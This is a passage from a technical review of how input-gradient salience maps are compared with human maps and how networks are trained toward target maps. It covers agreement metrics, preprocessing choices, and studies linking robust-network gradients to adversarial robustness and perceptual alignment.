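The scaled target is 0.5 at each marked pixel and the scaled absolute gradient is 0.375, so the divergence is log(0.5 / 0.375) = 0.29. The location of the remaining 0.25 doesn't matter, because pixels where the target is 0 add nothing to the sum. But the divergence is infinite if the salience map is 0 at a marked pixel, as in the middle column of the table, where the second pixel's negative value has become 0.

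Software avoids infinities by adding a tiny constant, which largely determines the score. The middle column's divergence is 17.6 with the constant Bylinskii and colleagues used, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and 11.1 with the 10⁻¹⁰ used in Wang and Vallejo's gaze study. Adding 0.02 to every pixel reduces the divergence to 1.6 and leaves the Pearson correlation at 0.43.

None of these measures accounts for the distance between two regions. If the target marks pixel 3, the Pearson correlation is −0.2 whether the model's only bright pixel is number 4 or number 6. Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one map into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. It is 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. However, it is slow to compute and hard to optimise, which makes it awkward to use as a training loss.

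Bylinskii and colleagues scored several simple maps on 300 photographs, each viewed by 39 people:

| Map | Pearson | NSS | AUC | KL (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One viewer, predicting the others | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.80 | 6.19 |
| Spot in the centre | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 1.24 |
| Viewers' map of another photograph | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 6.12 |
| Flat map | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 2.09 |

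A real person predicts other people's gaze much worse than a flat map does when the score is KL divergence. One viewer looks at only a few places in two seconds, so most of their map is at or near 0, and KL divergence penalizes those low values wherever somebody else looked. This makes the human score unsuitable as a noise ceiling. In the AUC column, the centre spot scores almost as well as the human viewer, which leaves very little room to distinguish a good model from a centred blob.

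### Size and direction

Squared distance is the simplest mismatch to put into a training loss:

squared distance = Σ (gᵢ − tᵢ)²

The squared distance depends on the gradient's size as well as its direction, so training can reduce it without making the map any more like the target. If every value of the signed gradient shrinks to a tenth, the squared distance falls from 2.82 to 2.01, while the cosine stays at 0 and the drawn map looks the same after the usual rescaling. In general, a small shrinkage reduces the distance whenever Σgᵢtᵢ is less than Σgᵢ², where g is the gradient and t is the target. This includes every gradient unrelated to the target.

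Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, analysed a closely related problem. To keep a network's gradient stable when the input changes slightly, earlier methods had penalised the distance between the gradients at two nearby inputs. They showed that multiplying the last layer's weights by a small positive number shrinks both gradients, and therefore the distance between them, by the same factor, without changing the predicted class or the direction of the gradients. In one of their small trained networks, the distance between two gradients fell mainly because the gradients had become shorter, and they still pointed in very different directions.

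Shrinking the gradient cannot reduce its distance from a fixed, nonzero target map to 0, because an all-zero gradient still differs from the target (by a distance of 2 in the six-pixel example). Shrinking can do so when the target is zero, as with the penalties that Ross and colleagues and GradMask apply to irrelevant pixels. A network can satisfy those penalties by making all its gradients small, including those on relevant pixels. The classification loss partly counteracts this, since smaller logits make the predictions less confident.

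Cosine similarity doesn't change when the gradient shrinks, because it divides by the gradient's length. For the four-input model from the first section, the logit gradient (3, −2, 0, 0.5) has a squared distance of 8.25 from the target (1, 0, 0, 0). If we differentiate the probability instead, the squared distance is 0.52 at S = 2 and 0.96 at S = 5. The cosine is 0.82 in all three cases. A paper that switched from logits to probabilities could therefore report a large improvement in squared distance for an unchanged model.

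Because cosine similarity ignores size, a gradient can get the same score as one a billion times larger. Joo and colleagues worried that a penalty on direction alone would let the size of the gradients vary widely and make training unstable. In an extreme case, the gradient could keep its direction throughout the small region that the penalty covers, shrink almost to zero at the edge and reverse just outside it. They therefore combined this penalty with one that accounts for size.

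### What preprocessing does to the score

Blurring two maps or lowering their resolution can create agreement between them even when they don't overlap. Suppose that in a row of six pixels, the target marks only pixel 3 and the salience map marks only pixel 4. Their Pearson correlation is −0.2. Replacing each pixel in both maps with the average of itself and its neighbours raises the correlation to 0.33. Halving the resolution of the original maps, by averaging pixels in pairs, puts pixels 3 and 4 in the same cell and raises the correlation to 1.

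A mild blur can be justified, because eye trackers have measurement error and people don't paint with single-pixel accuracy. The amount should suit the data, and both maps usually need blurring. Bylinskii and colleagues blurred a correctly located prediction by different amounts and scored each version by histogram intersection. This method scales both maps to add up to 1, then sums the smaller of the two values at each pixel. The score peaked only when the blur matched the human map's, and it fell steeply with more or less blur.

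Wang and Vallejo blurred the human gaze map with a standard deviation of 30 pixels and the model maps with one of 60, because each model produced only 20 to 25 points, compared with thousands of gaze samples. They also counted every pixel where the gaze map exceeded 0.1 as fixated, whereas Bylinskii and colleagues used the fixation points themselves. NSS values from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

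Some scores include a tolerance for inaccurate maps. In the pointing game, *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* enlarged each object by a margin of 15 pixels, because one of the methods produced maps whose shorter side was only 7 pixels. The margin makes the comparison fairer to coarse maps but also makes small objects much easier to hit. A 10 × 10 pixel object becomes a 40 × 40 pixel target, with 16 times the original area.

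The way researchers combine the three colour channels also affects the score. In the same pointing-game experiments, taking the largest absolute value over the channels worked better for gradients than taking the mean, and a slight blur also helped. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* found no consensus in the literature, tried ten ways of combining the channels and reported the best one for each explanation method and each measure. This treats the methods evenly but gives best-case scores, because someone explaining a new model has no correct answers to help them choose among the ten.

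### When measures pick different winners

Preprocessing and the choice of measure can change which model ranks first. In Wang and Vallejo's study, four vision-language models predicted where people would look. Gemini Pro ranked first on Pearson correlation (0.571), NSS (1.131) and AUC (0.840) but last on KL divergence (2.75), where lower is better. GPT-4o had the best KL divergence (1.77).

Wang and Vallejo conclude that Gemini Pro finds the right places but distributes intensity less like people do. It may instead have left more of the scene near 0, since adding a small constant to every pixel can cut the KL divergence drastically without affecting the other three scores. We can't tell which explanation is right without rescoring the maps. The models' maps came from prompts, so the comparison shows how the measures behave but is not evidence about gradients.

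Scores that compare a map with an outline can conflict in the same way. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* tested a method that subtracts a map of the evidence for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant". On one network, the subtraction raised the pointing-game score from 79.3% to 85.1%. But it also raised the error rate from 38.7% to 57.0% when the task was to draw a box around the main object. The subtraction probably leaves only the object's most distinctive parts, which are good places to point at but too small to define a box. The two tests also used different photographs, so the difference in measures may not explain the whole reversal.

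Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, showed that measures can disagree about which map is best even when the true distribution of fixations is known. They invented a fixation distribution, sampled from it, and scored several maps derived from it. The best map for NSS was the distribution itself. For Pearson correlation and KL divergence, it was the distribution blurred as much as the human data, and for shuffled AUC, it was the distribution with the centre bias divided out. A single map submitted for all the measures will therefore score below the best possible value on some of them, however good the model is.

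One way to reduce disagreement between measures is to have each model predict probabilities and then derive a separate map for each measure. With this method, all the measures ranked six gaze models in the same order. An earlier paper, *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014), had found that most of the disagreement disappeared after adjusting each model's scale, blur and centre bias.

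This solution doesn't carry over easily to gradients. A gaze model predicts where people will look, so blurring its map to suit a measure only changes how the prediction is reported. An input gradient is a set of derivatives, and blurring it changes the information it gives about the model. Blurring could therefore improve the agreement score while making the map less faithful to the model.

Bylinskii and colleagues recommend Pearson correlation or NSS for general use because both treat missed regions and false alarms alike. KL divergence suits maps that are probability distributions, and AUC suits detection tasks. In a crowdsourced experiment they describe, people chose which of two maps looked more like a human one. Their choices agreed best with NSS, Pearson correlation and histogram intersection, and worst with KL divergence and earth mover's distance. This is a reason to prefer the first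 three metrics for measuring plausibility, though people making such comparisons mostly notice the brightest spots and overlook small values.

### Different attribution methods

An agreement score also depends on how the researcher extracts a map from the model. Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, compared three methods with ClickMe maps on 102 images from 17 classes. They used ResNet-50, a common image classifier, as the network or as its main component:

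- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels.
- Occlusion slides a black patch over the image and records how far the model's confidence drops at each position.
- ProtoPNet is a network that compares parts of an image with examples it has learned. Its map shows where the best match was, on a grid of 7 × 7 cells that the researchers enlarged to fit the image.

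The Spearman correlations with ClickMe were mostly weak but nearly always positive for relevance propagation, with a few strong cases. For occlusion and ProtoPNet, they were mostly near zero or slightly negative. Someone who tested only occlusion might therefore conclude that the classifier looks at different things from people, even though relevance propagation shows some resemblance in the same classifier.

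The comparison doesn't isolate differences between the methods. ProtoPNet is trained differently from an ordinary ResNet-50, so its map describes a different model. Dawoud and colleagues also discarded negative values and kept only the most relevant part of each map, usually about 10% of the image for relevance propagation and occlusion and a sixth for ProtoPNet. These correlations therefore can't be compared with the 0.58 between two ClickMe players, which Linsley and colleagues computed on complete, blurred maps. All three methods also differ from a plain input gradient.

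People could still recognise objects from maps that agreed poorly with human-drawn ones. Dawoud and colleagues gradually revealed each image to 76 registered participants, most relevant pixels first, and asked them to name the object. Participants succeeded in 81% of rounds with ClickMe maps, 84% with relevance propagation, 75% with occlusion and 88% with ProtoPNet, which revealed more pixels. The task tested whether they could name an object from a few visible parts, not whether they understood the classifier.

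### What a paper needs to report

A statement such as "our gradients reach 0.35 agreement with human maps" leaves out almost everything needed to interpret it. A usable version, with invented numbers, would read:

"We computed the gradient of the correct class's logit, kept the largest absolute value over the colour channels, and applied a 5-pixel Gaussian blur to both maps at 224 × 224. The mean Pearson correlation with individual people's maps was 0.35. It was 0.28 for a centre spot, 0.20 for people's maps of other images, and 0.55 between two people."

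With the baselines included, the model scores only slightly better than a spot in the centre. The baselines and the ceiling need the same blur, resolution and measure as the model's score, because each of these choices affects their scores too. For yes/no outlines, the paper should also give the threshold, any tolerance margin and the fraction of the image that the outlines cover.

Researchers who try several settings should choose one using separate images and apply it to every model. Otherwise, a model may win because its maps happen to suit one of the settings. Publishing the raw signed gradients would let others recompute the score with a different blur or measure and check whether the same model still wins.

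## What happened when networks were trained to match a robust model's gradients?

Networks that resist adversarial perturbations tend to have cleaner-looking gradients. Noack and colleagues asked whether training a network to have interpretable gradients makes it robust. Their target maps came from networks that were already robust, not from human drawings.

### Why an interpretable gradient might protect a network

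Researchers limit the size of an attack in one of two ways. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each pixel. An ℓ2 limit caps the overall length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the four-input model with gradient (3, −2, 0, 0.5), the worst attack lowers the score by 0.55 under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 and by 0.36 under an ℓ2 limit of 0.1. Halving the gradient would halve both reductions.

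Making all of a network's gradients tiny could protect it against small perturbations, but a network that hardly responds to its input can't classify anything. Noack and colleagues treat the size of the gradient as limited, so the network has to be sensitive to some features and not others. They conjecture that it works best when it is sensitive to features that people find meaningful, because small perturbations don't change those.

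This is a motivation for the experiment, not a proof. In an earlier draft, *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues argued that a network that responded evenly to changes in every direction would limit the damage from attacks, but that accuracy requires some unevenness. The final version drops the claim about even responses and points out that an attacker can always look for the most damaging direction after training. Both versions make the same conjecture.

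### The loss and the targets

The training loss has three parts:

loss = classification loss − λ₁ × cosine(g, t) + λ₂ × length of g

Here g is the gradient of the correct class's logit and t is the target map. The cosine does not depend on the gradient's size, so a separate term keeps the gradient small.

Noack and colleagues made each target in three steps:

1. They trained a network adversarially against ℓ2 attacks. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and pulls the image back inside the limit whenever it strays out.
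2. For each training image, they computed the network's SmoothGrad map from 50 noisy copies, with a noise level of 0.15 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.
3. They set every value within one standard deviation of the map's mean to zero.

If a map's values follow a bell curve, the third step blanks about 68% of the map. Noack and colleagues wanted to remove the small values that a human observer would ignore.

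They compared these targets with plain gradients from the same robust network and with both kinds of map from an ordinary network. They also ran a scrambled-target control, in which they randomly shuffled the pixels of each robust SmoothGrad map, keeping its values but destroying the picture. Another baseline, Jacobian regularisation, uses no target map and instead shrinks the gradients of all the class logits.

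The table shows percentage accuracy under attack on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The limits for CIFAR-10 are fractions of 255 because colour values usually run from 0 to 255.

| Training method | MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.20 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 80/255 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 9.32 | 11.84 | 0.01 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 60.58 | 58.96 | 2.51 |
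| Scrambled robust SmoothGrad targets | 54.36 | 58.20 | 1.87 |
| Ordinary network's SmoothGrad targets | 55.98 | 53.84 | 1.84 |
| Robust network's plain gradients | 64.03 | 62.45 | 8.20 |
| Robust network's SmoothGrad targets | 66.92 | 63.71 | 14.25 |
| Adversarial training (the source of the robust targets) | 73.01 | 75.14 | 25.37 |

Matching the robust SmoothGrad targets made the networks far more robust than standard training did, and more robust than Jacobian regularisation in all three columns. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 99.50% to 98.18% on MNIST and from 95.00% to 85.69% on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was more robust and also more accurate on unaltered images, at 90.34%. Noack and colleagues say they don't intend the method as a practical defence, since it needs a network that is already robust.

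### How much of the gain needs a meaningful target?

On MNIST, the robust SmoothGrad targets raised accuracy under attack by 57.6 points over standard training. The scrambled targets, which show nothing meaningful, raised it by 45.0 points, or 78% as much. The size term in the loss explains this. Each image has its own random shuffle, so the network can't learn a rule for aligning its gradients with the targets. It can still make its gradients smaller, which gives some protection.

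The same calculation gives results that vary widely across the four CIFAR-10 attacks. The second column of the next table shows the greatest overall length a perturbation can have under each attack's limit. An image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 makes a perturbation of length 1.74.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Greatest length | Gain, robust targets | Gain, scrambled targets | Scrambled as share of robust |
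| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ2 80/255 | 0.31 | 51.9 | 46.4 | 89% |
| ℓ∞ 4/255 | 0.87 | 45.9 | 28.5 | 62% |
| ℓ2 320/255 | 1.25 | 8.0 | 1.9 | 24% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 1.74 | 14.2 | 1.9 | 13% |

Scrambling the target only slightly reduces the gain against the smallest attack but removes almost all of it against the largest. This makes some sense, because a small gradient only means that the output changes slowly close to the image, and large perturbations go beyond that area. But the pattern doesn't hold on MNIST, where scrambled targets achieved 60% to 78% of the gain for the four ℓ∞ attacks and only 5% for the single ℓ2 attack. The total gain for the ℓ2 attack was just 7 points.

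The scrambled targets may also have been at a disadvantage. Noack and colleagues chose the weights λ₁ and λ₂ by trying combinations on the robust network's plain gradients, then reused them for every other kind of target. The network can't learn to match a scrambled target, as the cosine term requires, so a smaller λ₁ would probably have worked better. Jacobian regularisation, which uses no target and whose strength they tuned separately, achieved 89% of the gain on MNIST. It achieved only 18% of the gain on the hardest CIFAR-10 attack, so tuning is unlikely to explain the advantage of an intact target there.

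Noack and colleagues also scrambled the MNIST targets, shuffling from 10% to 100% of the pixels in steps of 10%, and trained three networks at each level. More scrambling led to smaller gradients and lower accuracy under attack. The networks with the most scrambled targets were the least robust, whereas they should have been the most robust if only gradient size mattered. Accuracy on unaltered images fell too, from 98.13% to 97.37%, which is far too little to account for a drop of about 12 points under attack. These results are the best evidence in the paper that the content of a target matters and not only the pressure to shrink the gradient.

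### Was it interpretability that made the networks robust?

The scrambling experiments don't establish Noack and colleagues' conclusion that the interpretability of gradients is "a crucial factor for adversarial robustness". Shuffling a target map makes it unreadable to people, but it also destroys the map's other information about how the robust network responds to that image. A network trained on intact maps might do better because the maps are readable or because they carry that information. Giving each image another image's map would have been a useful further control, since the maps would have stayed readable but described the wrong images.

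The study had no human participants, so Noack and colleagues judged how interpretable the targets were from a figure rather than measuring it. They point out that the map for a handwritten 3 has dark, negative spots where extra strokes would turn it into a 6 or an 8, which matches how a person might explain the difference. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, they note that even the ordinary network's SmoothGrad maps sometimes highlight the head and neck of a bird or the rear of an aeroplane.

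That observation is a problem for their conclusion. A map that sometimes shows a bird's head is surely more interpretable than a shuffled one, yet on CIFAR-10 the ordinary network's SmoothGrad targets gave 53.84% accuracy under the smallest attack, while the scrambled robust targets gave 58.20%. Plain gradients from the ordinary network gave only 45.04%. If robustness followed interpretability, the scrambled targets should have come last. The untuned loss weights could be partly responsible, but the ranking fits the idea that targets from a robust network help, while those from an ordinary network can interfere.

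Noack and colleagues anticipated the objection that they were only copying robustness from one network to another, a process known as distillation. They reply that SmoothGrad targets, which look more human-like than plain gradients from the same robust network, usually worked better. They also argue that a pure copy shouldn't surpass the original, but networks trained on SmoothGrad targets sometimes did so on MNIST. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.25, the student network scored 41.22% and the robust network it learned from scored 32.07%. At 0.30, the scores were 11.52% and 5.46%.

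The reply is reasonable but leaves another explanation open. A SmoothGrad map draws on 50 points around the image, so it holds more information than a plain gradient about how the robust network behaves farther from the image, where large perturbations end up. That could make it a better target even if it looked no better to a person. However, with targets from a CIFAR-10 network trained against stronger attacks, plain gradients did slightly better than SmoothGrad under both ℓ2 attacks (63.74% against 62.64%, and 12.56% against 12.42%). On CIFAR-10, no student beat its source under any of the attacks.

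### Targets from a poor teacher

A student network can also surpass its teacher when the teacher's maps are unremarkable. In *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, Chan, Tay and Ong (2019) took a network adversarially trained on MNIST digits, replaced its last layer and briefly trained the new one on CIFAR-10. They then froze the network and used it as a teacher for a much larger CIFAR-10 network. The teacher received only the central part of each photograph, without colour.

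The student network trains only on unperturbed images. Its loss compares its gradients of the classification error with those of the robust teacher in two ways. The first term is the squared distance between the two networks' gradients for the same image. The second uses a third network, the discriminator, which takes a gradient map and predicts which of the two networks produced it. The discriminator trains to predict correctly, while the student trains to make it predict incorrectly.

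| Model on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, 20-step PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 95.0% | 0% |
| MNIST network with retrained last layer | 33.4% | 0.12% |
| Student of the MNIST network | 93.6% | 43.5% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.9% |

The second row is a version of the teacher whose last layer was retrained for longer. It misclassifies two photographs in three and is almost never correct under attack. Chan and colleagues describe its gradients as sparse and suggest that it is limited to features suited to black-and-white digits. Its gradient maps can hardly show well what makes a photograph a frog, yet the student that learned from such maps came close to an adversarially trained network.

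Chan and colleagues explain the result with a theorem that gives an upper bound on a single network's robustness. The bound rises as the network's gradient lines up with the image, and matching the teacher's gradients passes the teacher's bound on to the student. But an upper bound only limits how robust a network can be, so a high one doesn't guarantee any robustness. They acknowledge that the bound isn't tight and rely on their experiments as evidence.

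Another experiment varied the two terms of the loss, with a CIFAR-10 teacher and a student learning CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. With the full loss, the student's accuracy under attack was 21.7%. It was still 16.0% without the squared distance, but only 3.9% without the discriminator. The discriminator receives gradient maps but not the images they belong to, so it can only push the student's gradients to look like the teacher's in general. Most of the robustness therefore came from the general character of the maps, and closely matching the right map for each image added less. An agreement score, which compares maps image by image, could miss the part of the training that had the largest effect. The discriminator also caused most of the drop in accuracy on unaltered images, which fell from 78.4% to 62.4% once it was at full strength.

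### Attacks that follow the gradient

Noack and colleagues tested their networks only with PGD, and Chan and colleagues used PGD and its one-step predecessor. Both attacks follow the input gradient, which the training altered. A network might pass such a test because its gradients no longer lead the attack to damaging perturbations, even though these still exist near the input.

One of Chan and colleagues' students shows how much the number of attack steps can matter. Its teacher had trained on a larger set of photographs, and a small learned filter enlarged the images to fit the teacher's input. The student's accuracy was 58.8% under a 5-step attack, 32.4% under 20 steps and 18.7% under 100. Another student of the same teacher, with ordinary image resizing, fell only from 52.5% to 45.1% and then 43.0%. The student of the MNIST network fell from 63.6% at 5 steps to 43.5% at 20. Chan and colleagues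 don't report its accuracy under longer attacks, so its near-tie with adversarial training may not hold under those attacks.

For their main MNIST tests, Noack and colleagues used a more demanding 40 steps, started each attack from three random points, and averaged the three accuracies. A stricter count would treat an image as lost if any of the three attempts succeeded. Researchers now often add AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks that includes one that uses no gradients. It tends to find a few more errors than PGD, even on networks with ordinary adversarial training. The exact robustness figures in these papers are therefore probably too high, and the amount may differ between targets, but this doesn't mean the robustness is an illusion.

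### Guided backpropagation as the target

A target can also come from the network itself. Guided backpropagation is a way of drawing cleaner maps by changing the rule for computing a gradient. On the way back from the output to the input, an ordinary gradient passes through a ReLU unit whenever the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also requires the signal coming back to be positive, and replaces negative signals with 0. Take this small network:

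S = 2 × ReLU(x₁) − 3 × ReLU(x₂)

At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the gradient is (2, −3) and the guided map is (2, 0). The guided map is tidier, but it leaves out x₂, which has the larger effect.

Torres Figueroa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning Paradigm for Interpretable Gradients*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 so that their ordinary gradients would match their guided ones. At each training step they computed both maps for the current network and held the guided one fixed as the target. This needs no robust teacher, though each step takes five passes through the network instead of two. In the small example, the network could satisfy the loss by changing the weight −3 to 0, so that it no longer used x₂ as evidence against the class. Matching this target can therefore change what a model relies on and not only how its map looks. (They differentiated the classification error and not a class score,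 so the signals that guided backpropagation kept were the ones that raise the error.)

The effects were small. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 73.42% to 72.86%. Torres Figueroa and colleagues scored maps from Grad-CAM and similar methods, but showed the input gradients only as pictures. In one test, they multiplied each image by its Grad-CAM map, which darkens the pixels the map ranks low, and measured how much confidence the network lost. The average loss fell from 30.16% to 28.09%. Three other measures also improved slightly, but the removal test did not. This test blacks out the highest-ranked pixels first, and a better map makes confidence fall faster. Results were slightly worse in nine of ten comparisons (five mapping methods on each of two networks).

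If matching the guided map caused these gains, the weight on the matching term should affect them. Torres Figueroa and colleagues varied the weight from 0.001 to 10, and the average loss of confidence ranged from 28.09% to 30.53% with no clear trend. Most settings did better than the ordinary network, but the tables don't include the spread over repeated runs, so differences of this size could be partly due to chance. They ran no test with people. Guided backpropagation is also an awkward target because it fails basic checks of whether a map depends on the model it is supposed to explain. Noack and colleagues chose SmoothGrad partly because it passes these checks.

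### Why robust gradients look clean

Using a robust network's maps as interpretable targets assumes that they look clean because the network processes images more like people do. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, give a mathematical explanation for part of this clean appearance that doesn't depend on any similarity to human vision.

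Suppose one linear model has gradient (2, 0, 0, 0) and another has gradient (1, 1, 1, 1). Both gradients have length 2, so the worst ℓ2 attack with a limit of 0.1 changes either score by 0.2. An ℓ∞ attack with the same limit can change every input by 0.1 at once. It changes the first score by 0.2 but the second by 0.4, because its effect depends on the sum of the absolute gradient values. Training against ℓ∞ attacks therefore favours gradients with a few large values and many near zero. The resulting map has bright marks on a dark background, so it looks tidy regardless of which parts of the image are marked.

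Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and two classes, in the limit of more data, wider networks and smaller attacks. The proof covers a close variant of adversarial training, and they studied deeper networks only by experiment. They measured sparsity with a score that is 0 when all the values in a map are equally large and 1 when only one value isn't zero. In a one-hidden-layer network that separates frogs from ships, ℓ∞ adversarial training raised the score from 0.12 to 0.20. It also increased sparsity in deep networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and stronger attacks in training increased it more.

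Lunk and colleagues also gave robust networks a photograph of a hummingbird and computed the gradients for "goldfish" and "tennis ball", neither of which was in the picture. The resulting maps were still sparser and more structured than an ordinary network's. A clean map is therefore weak evidence that the network has found what a person would point to. The theory also explains why few pixels are bright, but not why the bright ones often fall on the object's outline.

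The sparsity argument applies only to ℓ∞ training. For ℓ2 training, the theory predicts no such effect, and in the experiments the sparsity score barely changed or fell slightly. Noack and colleagues took their targets from ℓ2-trained networks because these worked better in preliminary trials. The sparsity of their maps therefore comes more from setting small values to zero, a step they chose by hand with human observers in mind.

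### Can a robust model stand in for a person?

If robust networks did see as people do, they should also sort images into categories as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with images designed to make robust models disagree. They took four robust ImageNet classifiers and proceeded as follows for each image:

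1. They picked two of the classifiers and two categories, such as "lion" and "race car".
2. A search program adjusted the input to an image generator until one classifier was confident of the first category and the other classifier was confident of the second.
3. Ten people saw the image and chose between the two categories.

Altogether, 60 people judged 1,008 images. Each image was designed for two classifiers, which agreed with people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

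The average over the four classifiers has to be about 50%, because the two classifiers compared on each image always disagree and exactly one of them matches each person's choice. The figures near 50% are therefore weaker evidence against the classifiers than they seem. One classifier could still have matched people well while the others scored lower, and Reznik and colleagues confirmed in simulations that a classifier with human-like judgement would have scored about 86%. None of the four matched people much better than the others did, even on images where all ten people agreed.

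The results for 17 other robust classifiers are easier to interpret because these models had no part in making the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Pairs of these models agreed only 67.2% of the time, so judgments of these images depend heavily on which robust model is used. More robust models did not agree noticeably more with people.

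All the images came from a search for cases where robust models disagree, so agreement on ordinary photographs is likely to be much higher. Reznik and colleagues also tested category choices, not salience maps, and their classifiers were trained against ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, unlike the smaller networks that supplied Noack and colleagues' targets. A robust model may still be a better substitute for a person than a non-robust model is. Reznik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to agree with the robust model when the two kinds of model disagreed. But adversarial training only requires a model's answer to stay the same within a small distance of each training image. It does not directly specify where one category should end and another begin, and it uses people's judgements only through the labels.

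## Can the image itself or a generative model supply the target?

Noack and colleagues took their most successful targets from robust networks, so their student networks may have gained robustness by copying a robust network rather than because the targets were readable. Other researchers have taken targets from the photographs or from generative models, which learn to produce new images. Much of this work aims for "perceptually aligned" gradients, a property that researchers at first judged only by eye.

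### Following the gradient towards a class

Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2019 that adversarially trained networks have gradients that look meaningful to people. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, define perceptually aligned gradients by the effect of repeatedly changing any photograph in small steps along the gradient to raise the score of a chosen class. Visible features of that class appear if the network was adversarially trained, but with an ordinary network the photograph only becomes grainier.

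Kaur and colleagues found the same effect with randomised smoothing, another robustness method, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the input. They let each ImageNet photograph change by a Euclidean distance of up to 40, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For a 224 × 224 image, that limit allows a typical change of about 0.1 per colour value, which is easy to see. They also generated pictures from random starting images. The results resembled the chosen class but were often incoherent. For example, a picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

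At each step, they averaged the network's gradients over 20 noisy copies of the image, which is the same calculation as SmoothGrad. Some of the cleaner appearance may therefore come from the averaging, although they had also trained the network on noisy images. Raising the class's logit gave more convincing results than lowering the classification error. Heavier smoothing tended to produce a single object, while lighter smoothing scattered the object's features around the image.

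This test also evaluates a long sequence of gradients, whereas a salience map shows only one. Each step starts from a slightly different image, so a feature that emerges after many steps may not be visible in the gradient for the original photograph.

A network needs little robustness for its gradients to look aligned with the image. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against ℓ∞ attacks of different strengths. Under an attack of 8/255, the network with the weakest training, against changes of up to 1/255, classified only 4.53% of images correctly, compared with 47.37% for a network trained against changes of up to 8/255. Yet the gradients of both looked aligned with the image, and large perturbations made cats look like dogs and frogs look like deer.

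Weak adversarial training also worked best on a task with a measurable result, drawing boxes around birds. Aggarwal and colleagues drew the boxes using heat maps from an internal layer, and counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box exceeded 0.5. The ordinary network got 60.37% of the boxes right, compared with 77.93% for the network with the weakest adversarial training and 69.93% for the one with the strongest. These heat maps aren't input gradients, but the result is a first sign that more robustness doesn't always mean better maps.

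### The image as the target

Parts of the photograph often reappear in a robust network's gradient, and this is one reason people call such gradients interpretable. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, turned the resemblance into an agreement score:

alignment = |Σ xᵢgᵢ| / (length of g)

Here x is the image and g is the gradient of the predicted class's logit. The score equals the length of x times the absolute cosine of the angle between x and g, so it doesn't depend on the length of g.

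For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, this alignment is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. Without its constant of 1, the linear model from the first section has a score of 1 and a gradient of length 3.64 at the input (1, 2, 5, 4). The shortest path to the decision boundary, where the score is 0, runs directly against the gradient and has length 1 / 3.64 = 0.27. The alignment is also 0.27, because without the constant the score equals Σ xᵢgᵢ. If we put the constant back, the distance doubles to 0.55 but the alignment stays at 0.27.

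Deep networks contain many constants and aren't linear, so the two quantities can diverge. Etmann and colleagues compared 16 MNIST networks and seven ImageNet networks, made robust to different degrees by penalising the size of the loss gradient. The median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary on ImageNet, but rose and then levelled off on MNIST.

Within a single ImageNet network, however, they saw no correlation between an individual photograph's alignment and its distance from the boundary. Σ xᵢgᵢ was also negative about as often as positive before they took its absolute value. So if the gradient resembled either, it was about as likely to resemble the photograph's negative as the photograph itself, and the score counts both as alignment.

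Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability. In an MNIST digit, the background pixels are 0, so the gradient there adds nothing to the sum. If a map correctly shows how an extra stroke would turn a 3 into an 8, the values for that stroke lower its alignment, because they still make g longer.

The score also depends on how the pixels are coded. For example, a two-pixel model S = 3x₁ + x₂ has an alignment of 3 / 3.16 = 0.95 on the image (1, 0). If we store every image as its negative, this image becomes (0, 1) and the same classifier has the gradient (−3, −1). The alignment drops to 0.32, even though the classifier's decisions stay the same.

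A more basic problem with using the image as the target is that it is the same for every class and model. Given a photograph of a dog chasing a cat, a gradient that simply copied the photograph would have perfect alignment for both "dog" and "cat", even though it would reproduce the lawn as faithfully as the animals. People would find such a map familiar but would not learn from it what distinguishes the two classes.

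Etmann and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a training penalty that makes the image the target:

penalty = (length of x)² × (length of g)² − (Σ xᵢgᵢ)²

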